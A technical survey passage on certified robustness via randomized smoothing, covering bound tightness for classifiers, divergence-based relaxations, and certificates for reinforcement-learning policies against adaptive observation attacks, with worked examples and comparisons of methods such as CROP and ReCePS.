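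However, the method allows the cuts for different pixels to depend on each other, and this can make the radius far too small. Suppose λ = 2 and all pixels share the same cut. Three quarters of the noisy copies are then plain grey images, whatever the input. If A has 90% of the votes, the other copies can supply at most 25 percentage points, so the grey copies must supply at least 65. No attack can affect the grey copies, so A wins for every possible input, but the formula gives a radius of only 1.6.

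The slope bound is tight if some base model reaches the limit between some pair of inputs. The radius is tight only if a model can lose votes at that rate all the way from p down to one half, and no model can do so here. The formula is the same as for independent uniform noise, with λ in place of γ, and for that noise it is tight if pixel values are unbounded. In practice, Levine and Feizi avoid identical cuts by giving each pixel a fixed offset, so their counterexample does not settle whether the radius is tight for the version they used. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, that version certified 36% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 4, compared with 27% for independent uniform noise.

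### Replacing the attack with a divergence

Sorting the outcomes requires the probability of every group, which can be hard to calculate. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) instead uses an f-divergence to measure how much an attack changes the noise distribution. An f-divergence is the average of a convex function of the likelihood ratio L over noisy copies without the attack. The function L ln L gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If no allowed attack produces a divergence above ε, it is enough to find the worst case among all distributions within that limit.

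For two classes, this guarantees A's majority as long as the KL divergence is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). The expression is the smallest divergence that can move half of the probability into a region that originally had only 1 − p. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that changing r labels, with a flip rate of q, produces a divergence of r(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.2, this is 0.83 per label. The vote shares that A needs under the two methods are:

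| Labels changed by the attacker | Share needed, tight bound | Share needed, KL bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The KL bound is looser because it covers distributions that no attack can produce. For example, when p = 0.9 and one label is changed, a distribution that multiplies the probability of every B outcome by 5 and divides that of every A outcome by 1.8 gives B half of the votes. Its divergence is 0.51, which is within the limit of 0.83. But the attacker cannot produce this distribution, because changing one label can only multiply the probability of an outcome by 4 or by 0.25.

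Enlarging the set of distributions is the only step that can loosen the bound. *CRFL* (2021), which applies the framework to noise on a model's parameters, states that the certificate holds for every distribution within the divergence limit if and only if the optimum of a certain convex problem is not negative. The bound is therefore tight for the enlarged set, but not necessarily for the actual attacks. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the same loss reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51 under the KL bound.

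Divergences can give tight bounds if enough of them are used together. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Dvijotham and colleagues proved this for the full family of hockey-stick divergences. For a number t, the hockey-stick divergence H adds up the amounts by which the probability of each outcome under attack exceeds t times its probability without the attack. A region with probability c without the attack then has probability at most tc + H under attack. In the bit example with p = 0.9, the region for B has c = 0.1. Choosing t = 4 gives H = 0 and limits B to 0.4, which leaves A with the tight value of 0.6. Choosing t = 1 gives H = 0.6 and limits B to 0.7, which guarantees A only 0.3. Each t gives a straight-line limit like the one from differential privacy in the previous section, and taking the lowest line at each c gives the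 true curve.

Yang and colleagues object that using the whole family is infeasible in practice. Dvijotham and colleagues themselves used hockey-stick divergences only for Gaussian noise, because these divergences are harder to estimate for other kinds. The KL divergence is easier to handle because it adds up over independent pieces of noise. Researchers have also used divergences to bound the reward of policies.

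## Why does a policy that acts over many steps need a new proof?

Kumar and colleagues smooth a policy by adding fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every observation. The policy sees only one noisy copy of each observation, whereas a smoothed classifier takes a vote over thousands of noisy copies of its input. Because there is no majority vote to protect, the certificate concerns the probability of some outcome of the whole episode, such as winning a round of Pong. It must bound how far an attacker with a total ℓ2 budget of B can reduce that probability from p, its value without an attack.

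The classifier formula applies to a whole episode if the attacker chooses every perturbation before the episode starts. The episode can then be treated as a single long input, because the noise from all the steps forms one long list of Gaussian numbers and the attack shifts this list by a distance of at most B. This argument fails if the attacker adapts the perturbations during the episode, so the policy needs a new proof.

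### A two-step example

Kumar and colleagues use a two-step episode with fixed true observations to show the problem. The agent's first action depends on its first noisy observation, so an attacker who watches the action learns something about the noise. The attacker's second perturbation can then depend on the noise from the first step.

For example, let σ = 1 and B = 1, and let the true observation be 0 at both steps. A robot steps right if its first noisy observation is positive and left if it is negative. At the second step, it falls if it is on the right and the noisy observation is above 1.28, or if it is on the left and the noisy observation is below −1.28. Without an attack, it stays upright 90% of the time on either side.

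Raising the second observation hurts the robot if it has stepped right but helps it if it has stepped left, and an attacker who has to plan ahead doesn't know which way it will step. The best plan is to raise the first observation by about 0.45, which makes a step to the right more likely, and the second by about 0.89. The robot then stays upright 76% of the time. An adaptive attacker leaves the first observation alone, waits for the robot to step, and then raises the second observation by 1 if it stepped right or lowers it by 1 if it stepped left. Against this attack, the robot stays upright with probability Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%.

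On a plot of the two noisy observations, the episodes without an attack form a round cloud. The planned attack moves the cloud without changing its shape. The adaptive attack cuts the cloud in half and moves the halves in opposite directions, so the attacked distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian. The proof for classifiers depended on the region with low likelihood ratios having a single flat boundary, which it no longer has under the adaptive attack.

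The proof still fails if we condition on the attacker's choices and then average over them. If we know that the attacker pushed the second observation up, we also know that the first noise was positive, so that noise is no longer Gaussian. Still, 61% is exactly the value the classifier formula gives for p = 0.9 and a shift of 1. Kumar and colleagues prove that no adaptive attacker, in any environment, can push the result below the value this formula gives.

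### The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma

Their proof works with the full transcript of an episode, which includes every state, observation and action. It also includes the offset ηᵢ at each step i, meaning the noise plus the attacker's perturbation εᵢ. The environment and the policy respond to a given offset in the same way whether or not an attacker contributed to it, so their probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio. For an attacker who follows a fixed rule, the ratio is

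exp( Σ ηᵢ·εᵢ/σ² − Σ‖εᵢ‖²/(2σ²) ),

where the sums run over all steps. This looks like the formula for a classifier, but each εᵢ is now a function of everything that happened before it.

The first part of the proof removes any randomness in the attacker's choices. Given the history so far, each perturbation leaves the policy with some probability of a good outcome, and an attacker who picks a perturbation at random achieves the average of these probabilities. Always picking the most damaging perturbation is at least as effective, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest of the values averaged. Applying this at each step turns any attacker into a deterministic one who does at least as much damage.

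Next, Kumar and colleagues show that the attacker loses nothing by using the whole budget. Just before the last noise is drawn, only one Gaussian remains uncertain, as in the classifier problem. The low-ratio region is then a half-space, and lengthening the last perturbation in the same direction makes the noisy observation less likely to land in it. The attacker can therefore lengthen that perturbation until it uses up the budget without raising the worst-case probability.

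The remaining part moves the budget towards the start of the episode. If the perturbation in the last step points along the first coordinate, its length is whatever budget remains, so the attacker knows it as soon as they have chosen the previous perturbation, without needing to see the noise at that earlier step. The two perturbations then form one fixed vector, and the noise from the two steps forms one Gaussian. The worst-case probability depends only on the vector's length, so moving its full length to the first coordinate of the earlier step and leaving the last step unperturbed does not change the bound. Repeating this merge one step earlier each time puts the whole budget B into the first coordinate of the first observation.

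That leaves a one-dimensional problem with a single shift of length B. If an outcome has probability at least p without an attack, its probability under any adaptive attack within the budget is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

This is the classifier formula with B as the size of the shift, and it does not depend on the number of steps in an episode. For outcomes that the attacker wants to make more likely, the upper limit has a plus sign in place of the minus. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing an environment-policy pair that attains it.

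The attack at the end of the proof serves only to calculate the worst case. In Pong, spending the whole budget on one pixel of the first frame would probably achieve very little, and Kumar and colleagues note that this attack need not be the strongest one against a given policy. Adapting can help an attacker a great deal in a particular environment, as it does against the robot, but it does not lower the minimum over all environments and policies, which the certificate has to cover.

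The adaptive theorem also shows that an earlier bound on the percentiles of the reward, from *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), holds against adaptive attackers. Wu, Li and colleagues treat the noise over H steps as one long input and limit each perturbation to ε, which gives a formula with ε√H in place of B. They warn that their method cannot be used against an adaptive attacker, because its proof fixes the noise in advance. The adaptive theorem applies to their bound because perturbations of at most ε at each of H steps have a total size of at most ε√H.

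### A shorter derivation

The following derivation, which is not in Kumar and colleagues' paper, confirms their formula and shows why adaptation does not change it. If the attacker always uses its full budget B, the second sum in the likelihood ratio is constant, and only S = Σ ηᵢ·εᵢ varies.

Consider S without an attack, so that each ηᵢ is pure noise and εᵢ is the perturbation that the attacker's rule would choose. Given the history before step i, εᵢ is fixed and the noise is fresh. The product ηᵢ·εᵢ is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance σ²‖εᵢ‖², and for any number λ, the mean of exp(ληᵢ·εᵢ) is exp(λ²σ²‖εᵢ‖²/2). Dividing by this factor at every step gives the running product

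exp( λ Σ ηᵢ·εᵢ − λ²σ² Σ‖εᵢ‖²/2 ),

whose mean stays at 1 throughout the episode. At the end, the squared lengths always add up to B², so the mean of exp(λS) is exp(λ²σ²B²/2).

As a function of λ, this mean is the moment generating function of S, which determines the distribution of S. It equals the moment generating function of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²B², so S has exactly that distribution, however the attacker adapts. Under attack, each offset also contains εᵢ, which adds ‖εᵢ‖² to the sum, so S has mean B² and the same variance. A single shift of length B gives the same two distributions, so the likelihood ratio behaves exactly as in the one-step case, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the same bound.

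The argument works only if the squared lengths add up to B² in every episode. If an attacker sometimes stopped before reaching that total, S would follow a mixture of different normal distributions. Adding an imaginary last step, which has no effect on the outcome, solves this by letting the attacker use up the remainder.

### The same problem in privacy research

Researchers in differential privacy later proved an equivalent result. In their setting, a curator answers questions about a dataset and adds Gaussian noise to each answer. An analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers and tries to work out whether the dataset includes a particular person. That person's data shifts each answer, and the curator limits the sum of the squared shifts.

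Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove that the adaptive analyst learns no more from the whole sequence of answers than from one noisy number shifted by the full budget. They generate the sequence from such a number, one answer at a time, with exactly the distribution the analyst would see. Anyone who could detect the shifts in the sequence could therefore detect the single shift equally well. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, independently gave a different proof.

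A defender can use the same fact. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) certifies a classifier that processes an image in two noisy steps. The first step selects the parts of the image that matter, and the second concentrates on them. Although the second step depends on the noise in the first, the certified radius is the same as for a single step with noise σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². On ImageNet, this design raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to steps whose privacy guarantees also depend on earlier results, as long as the total stays under a fixed limit.

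The result for Gaussian noise does not automatically carry over to other noise. With Gaussian noise, the longer of two shifts is easier to detect at every false-alarm rate. With other noise, one shift may be easier to detect when false alarms must be rare, and another when they can be common. An adaptive attacker can gain by choosing between them based on what has happened so far. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that, apart from some degenerate cases, adaptation gives the attacker an advantage for some budget unless all combinations of the permitted moves can be ranked from harder to easier to detect. A policy smoothed with non-Gaussian noise therefore needs a separate argument about adaptive attackers.

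### From reward thresholds to the mean reward

The theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes, but many games have a range of scores. In Cartpole, for example, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. Kumar and colleagues apply the theorem separately to each outcome of the form "the reward is at least x". When rewards are whole numbers starting from zero, the mean reward is the sum of the probabilities of reaching 1 point, 2 points and so on, so adding up the guaranteed probabilities gives a guaranteed mean.

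Here is the calculation for a game with at most 3 points and B/σ = 0.5:

| Outcome | Probability without attack | Guaranteed probability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| At least 2 points | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| All 3 points | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| **Mean reward (sum)** | **2.20** | **1.72** |

A certificate that used only the mean of 2.20 would guarantee less, because it would also have to hold for a policy that scores 3 points in 73% of episodes and none in the rest. That policy's mean could fall to 1.65.

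The method comes from *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which certifies the average score that a classifier gives to a class. In its extreme example, the score is 0.55 on every noisy copy of the input. Knowing the full distribution of scores, one can prove that no perturbation changes the average. If one knows only the average, one has to allow for the worst case, a model that scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the others, and can then guarantee that the average stays above one half only within a radius of about 0.13σ.

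Adding up the separate worst cases gives a tight bound here. Such sums are often loose, because there may be no single model that is the worst case for all of them. But here the worst-case regions for the different thresholds are nested half-spaces with parallel boundaries, so a score that falls in steps along the direction of the attack attains every bound at once.

A user who cares about more than the average reward can bound other summaries of the reward. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify an exponential utility, which gives a lower value to policies with more variable rewards. They replace the attack with a limit on a divergence, much as Dvijotham and colleagues did for classifiers. Their method covers ℓp budgets for every finite p ≥ 1. For ℓ2 budgets, the threshold bounds would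 work too, because this utility always rises with the reward.

### Certifying the reward instead of every action

Earlier certificates for policies worked one step at a time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) calculates lower bounds on a network's Q-values, which are its predictions of the future reward from each action. Kumar and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers the network's predictions, not the reward the policy actually earns.

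Another approach is to certify that the action at each step stays the same, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) did in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They limit the perturbation separately at each step and assume that the attacker follows a fixed rule based only on the current state. If no action changes, the reward cannot change either, but one uncertified action breaks the guarantee for the episode.

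Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that the requirement that every action stay the same is very strict in Pong. The certified radius of an action was low while the ball flew towards the opponent and after it left the screen, when the policy had nothing important to do. It rose rapidly as the ball approached the policy's paddle. The radius depends on the gap between the predicted values of the best and second-best actions, which is small when the choice hardly matters. The least important moments of the game therefore limit any certificate with this requirement.

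Wu and colleagues also offer a method that allows actions to change. It searches all the action sequences an attacker could cause and reports the lowest reward. This gives an absolute lower bound instead of a bound on the mean, and it holds against adaptive attackers. However, the method works only in deterministic environments, covers one starting state at a time, and can take exponential time. Their runs lasted from a few hours to five days.

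Policy smoothing doesn't track individual actions, so it also works when actions are continuous. In Mountain Car, where the policy sets a car's acceleration, almost any perturbation changes the action slightly, so a certificate that requires identical actions would be useless.

The two kinds of budget are not interchangeable. Over 100 steps, a certificate for an episode budget of 1 also covers a limit of 0.1 per step, but a certificate for 0.1 per step covers an episode budget of only 0.1.

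### What the theorem assumes

The attacker in the theorem may know the policy, the true state and all earlier noise, but must choose each perturbation before the policy draws the noise for that step. An attacker who could see the current noise could cancel part of it. The theorem also does not cover attacks that alter the policy's actions or the environment.

Many policies take several recent frames as input. Kumar and colleagues used four frames in their Pong experiments and five in their main Cartpole experiments. They assume that the attacker can perturb each frame only once, when it first arrives. The frame then keeps the same perturbation and noise while it stays in the policy's memory. If an attacker could change stored frames later, no new noise would be added after those changes, and the guarantee would not apply.

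The environment does not have to be Markovian, meaning that what happens at each step may depend on the whole history and not only on the current state and action. The proof does not restrict how the environment or the policy uses the past, so it covers policies with memory and games in which the policy sees only part of the state.

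## What does the environment that attains the policy bound look like?

Kumar and colleagues prove tightness with an environment much simpler than most of the games their bound covers. It lasts one step and offers two actions. The policy uses only the first coordinate of the noisy observation, such as the brightness of one pixel. If that coordinate is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above its true value, the policy takes the first action and receives the full reward. Otherwise it takes the second action and receives nothing.

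Without an attack, the noise in that coordinate stays below σΦ⁻¹(p) with probability p, by the definition of Φ⁻¹. If an attacker adds the whole budget B to the coordinate, the policy succeeds only when the noise stays below σΦ⁻¹(p) − B. This happens with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), which equals the bound from the previous section.

For p = 0.95 and σ = 1, the threshold lies 1.645 above the true value. A budget of 1 reduces this margin to 0.645 and the probability of success to about 0.74. The probability is about 0.87 with a budget of 0.5 and 0.36 with a budget of 2. If all we know about a policy is that it succeeds 95% of the time under noise, we cannot guarantee more than 0.74 at B = σ, because a higher guarantee would be false for this game.

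### Worst cases with many steps

The two-step robot in the previous section also attains the bound. A less artificial worst case, not in the paper, is a task in which errors accumulate. Suppose a ship's autopilot reads the speed of the sideways current at each of 100 steps and steers against it. The true current is always zero, but each reading contains noise with σ = 1, and steering against it moves the ship sideways by the noise value in metres. The ship's final distance from its course is the sum of the 100 noise values, which has a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the ship hits a rock whenever it ends more than 16.45 metres to the left, it arrives safely 95% of the time.

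An attacker with a budget of 1 can add 0.1 to every reading. This moves the final position by 10 metres, or one standard deviation, and the ship arrives safely 74% of the time. The result is the same for any number of steps n, because an attack spread evenly over the steps moves the sum by B√n, while the noise gives it a standard deviation of σ√n. Long games can therefore attain the bound if early errors persist until the end.

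### One game for every reward threshold

As the previous section explained, the mean-reward bound is tight because a score that falls in steps is the worst case for every threshold at once. Kumar and colleagues do not construct a game with such a score, but the derivation below extends their one-step game to have one.

Let p(x) be the probability that the reward is at least x without an attack. The reward in the new game is the largest x for which the noise in the first coordinate is at most σΦ⁻¹(p(x)). This reward therefore has the required distribution, and a shift of B lowers the probability of reaching every threshold to its guaranteed value at the same time.

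In the previous section's game, which has a maximum score of 3, the policy would earn 3 points when the noise is below 0, 2 points from 0 to 0.84σ, 1 point from 0.84σ to 1.28σ, and nothing above that. A shift of 0.5σ lowers the mean score from 2.20 to 1.72, the value that the certificate guarantees.

If the reward is approximately normal with standard deviation s, then in the worst game it falls almost linearly, by s points for each additional σ of noise. The full budget B then lowers the mean reward by sB/σ. If two policies have the same mean reward, the one whose reward varies less gets the better guarantee.

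This derivation also limits what later methods can achieve with the same data. In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) report higher certified mean rewards than policy smoothing under ℓ2 attacks, especially for large budgets in the game Freeway, and argue mathematically that their method is at least as strong. The method replaces the attack with a limit on a divergence. But its only data are the total rewards from noisy episodes, so any guarantee above 1.72 for the 3-point game would also apply to the game just described, which has the same reward distribution, and would be false there.

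A sound method that uses only this distribution therefore cannot have a better underlying bound. It could still give a higher number if its sampling margin were smaller, or if the baseline used too few thresholds. With whole-number rewards, using a threshold at every possible score does not loosen the bound. If neither explains the difference, the higher number isn't a valid guarantee for every game.

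### Tight over which games?

The bound is tight over all environment-policy pairs with the same reward distribution under noise. These pairs include games of any length, with any rules, and policies that use the observations in any way. Kumar and colleagues do not show that the bound is tight for a given game, episode length or reward structure. They describe their certificates as the best possible "unless restrictive assumptions about the RL game are made".

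The bound can still be attained when only the game's length is fixed, because the one-step game can be followed by any number of steps that give no reward. If both the game and the policy are fixed, the bound can be far below the true result.

The gap is largest for a policy that ignores its observations. If such a policy wins 95% of its games through a fixed sequence of moves, no attack on the observations can affect it, but the certificate at B = σ is only 0.74. Kumar and colleagues had to rule out a similar policy in their Atari experiments, because the original games are deterministic and an agent could memorise a winning sequence and ignore the screen. To prevent this, they used versions of the games that add randomness to the agent's actions.

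### The full game of Pong

The main Pong experiment ends after one goal, which typically takes around 100 steps. The smoothed policy's guaranteed reward there was higher than the reward the undefended policy earned under attack. In the full game, which ends when either side has scored 21 goals, the certificate was vacuous, and the guaranteed reward no longer exceeded what the undefended policy earned under attack.

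Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to the worst-case environment, in which any perturbation can affect all later rewards as much as possible. The rounds of a real Pong game are only loosely connected. The paddle positions and the ball's momentum carry over between rounds, but the ball's position does not, so one perturbation can have only a limited effect on the total score.

They also attribute it to the noise that certification requires. To do the same damage in every round, an attacker needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Certifying against that larger budget requires proportionally more noise in every frame, but a longer game does not make the policy any better at handling noisy frames. For 21 rounds, the noise must be about 4.6 times as strong as for one.

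A longer episode does not by itself weaken the bound. Khilji and colleagues prove the same bound for controllers that add Gaussian noise to their proposed actions, and apply it to a navigation task of up to 500 steps. A run succeeds if it incurs no safety cost before the robot reaches its first goal or runs out of time. For one controller, a total budget of about a tenth of σ reduced the guaranteed probability of success only from 0.69 to 0.66. These probabilities are a poor measure of whether the robot finishes the task, because 133 of the controller's 211 successful runs ran out of time. Pong is harder to certify because its score adds up many separate outcomes.

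### Twenty-one independent rounds

A toy game shows how much of the problem comes from this. The policy plays 21 independent rounds and receives one noisy observation in each. It wins a round if the noise in one coordinate is below zero, so without an attack it wins half the rounds on average. The attacker has a total budget of B = σ.

If we know only the mean, we have to allow for a policy that wins all 21 rounds in half of its games and none in the rest. A single shift of σ could reduce its share of wins to Φ(−1), or 0.16, whether a game has 21 rounds or 1,000.

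The whole reward distribution rules out that policy. The number of wins has a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of √21/2, or about 2.3. By the normal approximation, the attack can lower the mean by at most 2.3 wins, to 8.2 out of 21, or about 0.39.

An attacker who spreads the budget evenly can shift each observation by σ/√21, or 0.22σ. The policy then wins each round with probability Φ(−0.22), or 0.41. No attacker can do better in this game, even by adapting, because the damage to a round rises more slowly than the square of the shift, so an uneven split does less total damage.

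The next table repeats the calculation for larger budgets, using the exact distribution of wins instead of the normal approximation. At the largest budget, √21σ, the attacker can shift every observation by σ.

| Total budget | Guaranteed share, from the mean only | Guaranteed share, from the whole distribution | Share left by the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 2σ | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
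| 4.58σ | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

At small budgets, knowing that the rounds are independent adds little to knowing the reward distribution. For a fixed budget and many rounds, the certificate overestimates the possible loss by only about a quarter. The gap matters more when the budget is large enough to do serious damage in every round, as in the last row.

Kumar and colleagues certified full Pong from the whole reward distribution, so the failure did not come from using only the mean. The toy game suggests that loosely connected rounds do not fully explain it either, at least at small budgets. But unlike in the toy game, each round of real Pong has many observations, the rounds are not fully independent, a game can last from 21 to 41 rounds, and the policy need not win half of them.

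The certificate also has to exceed a higher baseline in the full game. An attacker has to spread the budget over many rounds against the undefended policy too, so that policy keeps more of its reward.

The smoothed policy may also have played badly. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, found that earlier smoothed agents earned much lower rewards than ordinary ones even without an attack. They trained an agent with a network that removes noise from each frame before the policy uses it. Without an attack, this agent averaged 20.4 in full Pong, where a perfect score is 21.

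### Which assumptions would help?

Further assumptions can tighten the bound only slightly in the toy game, because all of its randomness comes from noise that the attacker can shift. They can help more when scores also vary for other reasons. Suppose the game randomly chooses a weak or a strong opponent before the 21 rounds begin, and the policy wins each round with probability 0.9 against the weak opponent and 0.1 against the strong one. The policy still wins half the rounds on average, but most scores are now either very high or very low.

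When B = σ, the certificate computed from the whole reward distribution falls to 0.19, but the best attack leaves a score of 0.46 because the attacker cannot change the opponent. The certificate must also hold for a game in which the noise, rather than the opponent, determines whether the score is high or low.

A researcher who can identify the opponent can certify the two cases separately and average the results, which raises the guarantee to 0.44. This is valid because the game selects the opponent before the attack begins, so the attacker cannot influence the selection. Separating this source of randomness recovers almost all of the loss here, without assuming anything about how the rounds are connected.

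Another useful assumption limits how much of the reward each observation can affect. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to models that give many answers about one input, such as a label for every pixel of an image. The attacker must choose a single perturbed image to attack all the labels. If two labels depend on different parts of the image, the attacker must divide the budget between them.

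Suppose a model gives 21 answers, each depending on its own part of the input and each certified up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 has a squared budget of 1, and changing an answer uses at least 0.5² = 0.25 of it. The attacker can change at most four answers, so at least 17 are safe. Certifying each answer separately would guarantee none of them, because the attacker could use the whole budget on any one.

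The parts need not be completely separate. Schuchardt and colleagues add less noise to the regions that matter most for a label and more noise elsewhere. Each label's certificate then measures how sensitive that label is to changes in each region. An optimisation program finds the division of the perturbation budget among regions that could change the most labels. If every certificate covered the same kind of ball around the whole image, this step would not help, since a single perturbation could exceed every radius smaller than the budget.

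Rounds of Pong could stand in for the separate labels, but a proof would have to limit how much one round can affect the next. The paddle positions, the ball's momentum and the policy's memory can all carry a perturbation forward. The Pong policy uses four frames at a time, so a perturbed frame from the end of one round can still influence its first moves in the next.

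## How do certificates for policies compare in experiments?

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks. For each task and noise level, they ran the smoothed policy through 10,000 episodes without an attack and calculated a lower bound on its mean reward that holds with 95% confidence.

| Task | What the policy observes | Length of an episode | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Four measurements of the cart and pole | Up to 200 steps | One point per step the pole stays up |
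| Pong, one round | An 84 by 84 grey image | About 100 steps | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss |
| Freeway | An 84 by 84 grey image | 250 steps | One point per successful road crossing |
| Mountain Car | Position and velocity | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal in time, otherwise 0 |

### Attacks on undefended and smoothed policies

Kumar and colleagues also attacked undefended policies, which use no noise. Their attack saves its budget for the steps that matter. In the three tasks with a fixed list of actions, it targets only actions whose predicted future reward is well below that of the best action. It searches for a perturbation that makes the policy choose one of them and stops as soon as the choice changes, which leaves the rest of the budget for later steps. The researchers tried several definitions of "well below" and reported results for the most damaging one.

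In both Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed policy's guaranteed reward was higher than the undefended policy's reward under this attack. This result does not depend on the attack being strong, since a stronger one would only widen the gap. The paper claims this result for these two tasks but not for Freeway or Mountain Car.

The comparison depends on which undefended policy is the baseline. In Cartpole, a policy that uses the last five observations was much more vulnerable than one that uses only the current observation, probably because it has 20 inputs to attack instead of four. The extra inputs are unnecessary because the current observation describes the whole state. The smoothed policies still beat both baselines at large budgets.

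Attacking the smoothed policies was harder. Kumar and colleagues adapted a method that Salman and colleagues had used on smoothed classifiers. It finds a damaging perturbation by averaging the network's output over many noisy copies of the input (here 128). The policies still kept much more reward than their certificates guaranteed, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the bound is loose or the attack is weak.

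The attack may be weak because a smoothed policy acts on a single noisy copy of its observation instead of a vote over many. Even if an attacker makes a bad action best on average, the policy may still choose a good one. But the bound could also be far below the true reward in these games, since the tightness theorem does not rule that out.

### Certifying actions and searching for the worst episode

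CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, assumes a different attacker, who can perturb every observation by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. It also smooths differently in its method for certifying individual actions. At each step, the policy averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. The certified radius of that action is

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

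where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. This is the classifier formula for several classes, with rescaled Q-values in place of vote shares.

Suppose Q-values run from 0 to 10, the top two averages are 7 and 5, and σ = 0.1. The certified radius is then 0.026. If Q-values could run up to 20, the same two averages would give a radius of only 0.014. Nobody knows the true range of a neural network's outputs, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a finite set of states and clip any output that falls outside. They point out that the certificate is valid for any choice of range, because the policy uses the clipped values.

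CROP then calculates further radii for each state. For instance, an attacker whose perturbation is smaller than the second radius can only make the policy choose one of its top two actions. CROP uses these radii to search for the lowest reward, as the following small deterministic game illustrates.

Without an attack, the policy takes two actions and earns 10 points. The second action has a radius of 0.03, and changing it lowers the reward to 6. The first action has a radius of 0.05, and changing it leads to a new state where the policy would earn 8. But the next action there has a radius of only 0.02, and changing it as well lowers the reward to 2. The search gradually raises ε and explores each new branch as it becomes reachable. It guarantees 10 points for ε below 0.03, 6 points from 0.03 to 0.05, and 2 points from 0.05 until the attacker can cause some further action.

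This bound may be loose, because each radius is a lower bound and the search may therefore include episodes that no attacker could produce. It would be exact if an attacker could cause every action that the radii do not rule out.

CROP's other reward bounds come from running whole episodes with noise, as in policy smoothing. One uses a single limit on how fast the mean reward can change, equal to the range of the reward times √(2/π)/σ. This is the same slope that gave a loose radius for classifiers. Wu and colleagues call this bound loose and prefer the percentile bound. In the earlier game with a maximum score of 3, at B = 0.5σ, the median score under attack cannot fall below the 31st percentile of the scores without an attack, so the percentile bound guarantees a median of at least 2.

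Wu and colleagues applied CROP to policies trained with nine methods in Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a driving simulator called Highway. The methods' ranking depended on the game. They conclude that their certificates are "often tight" because attacks reduced the reward almost to the certified level. This is evidence that the bounds are nearly exact for those policies and games, but it is not a proof of tightness like that of Kumar and colleagues.

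### Can another method beat a bound that is already tight?

As the previous section showed, ReCePS, Mu and colleagues' method, cannot validly have a better underlying bound than policy smoothing. The details of the two methods suggest why its certified rewards are higher.

ReCePS replaces the attacker with a limit ε on an f-divergence and finds the lowest mean reward among all distributions within that limit. This search has an equivalent form with only two unknown numbers, ν > 0 and η:

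maximise ν( η − E[ f*(η + ε − J/ν) ] ).

Here J is the total reward of a noisy episode without an attack, E is the average over such episodes, and f* is the convex conjugate of the function f that defines the divergence. Any permitted ν and η give a lower bound, so they don't have to be optimal. Mu and colleagues choose ν and η using 1,000 episodes, then calculate the bound from 10,000 more, at 99% confidence.

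For ℓ2 attacks, the bound uses a hockey-stick divergence with a tuned parameter t. In the 3-point game with B = 0.5σ, the best choice is t ≈ 1.2, which gives a divergence of 0.13. The relaxed attacker can then move 13% of the probability straight to a score of zero and also make other low scores up to 1.2 times as likely. This lowers the mean score from 2.20 to 1.65, but no Gaussian shift can lower it below the tight bound of 1.72.

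Li and colleagues, whose risk-sensitive certificate builds on ReCePS, note that the relaxation is provably tight if it imposes the hockey-stick limits for all parameters at once. A single parameter is not enough. The next table compares the mean-reward bounds in the same game, ignoring sampling error:

| Method | Information used | Guaranteed mean |
|---|---|---|
| CROP, mean bound | Mean and range of the reward | 1.00 |
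| ReCePS, best single parameter | Reward distribution, through one divergence | 1.65 |
| Policy smoothing | Probability of reaching every score | 1.72 |

Mu and colleagues give a proof that their bound is at least as good as the policy smoothing bound, but the proof rewrites policy smoothing as a version of their own optimisation with a single hockey-stick divergence. Policy smoothing, as Kumar and colleagues define it, applies the Gaussian formula at each threshold, which amounts to choosing the best parameter for each threshold separately. The last step of the proof also replaces a weighted sum of fixed thresholds with the random reward J, which is not equal to that sum.

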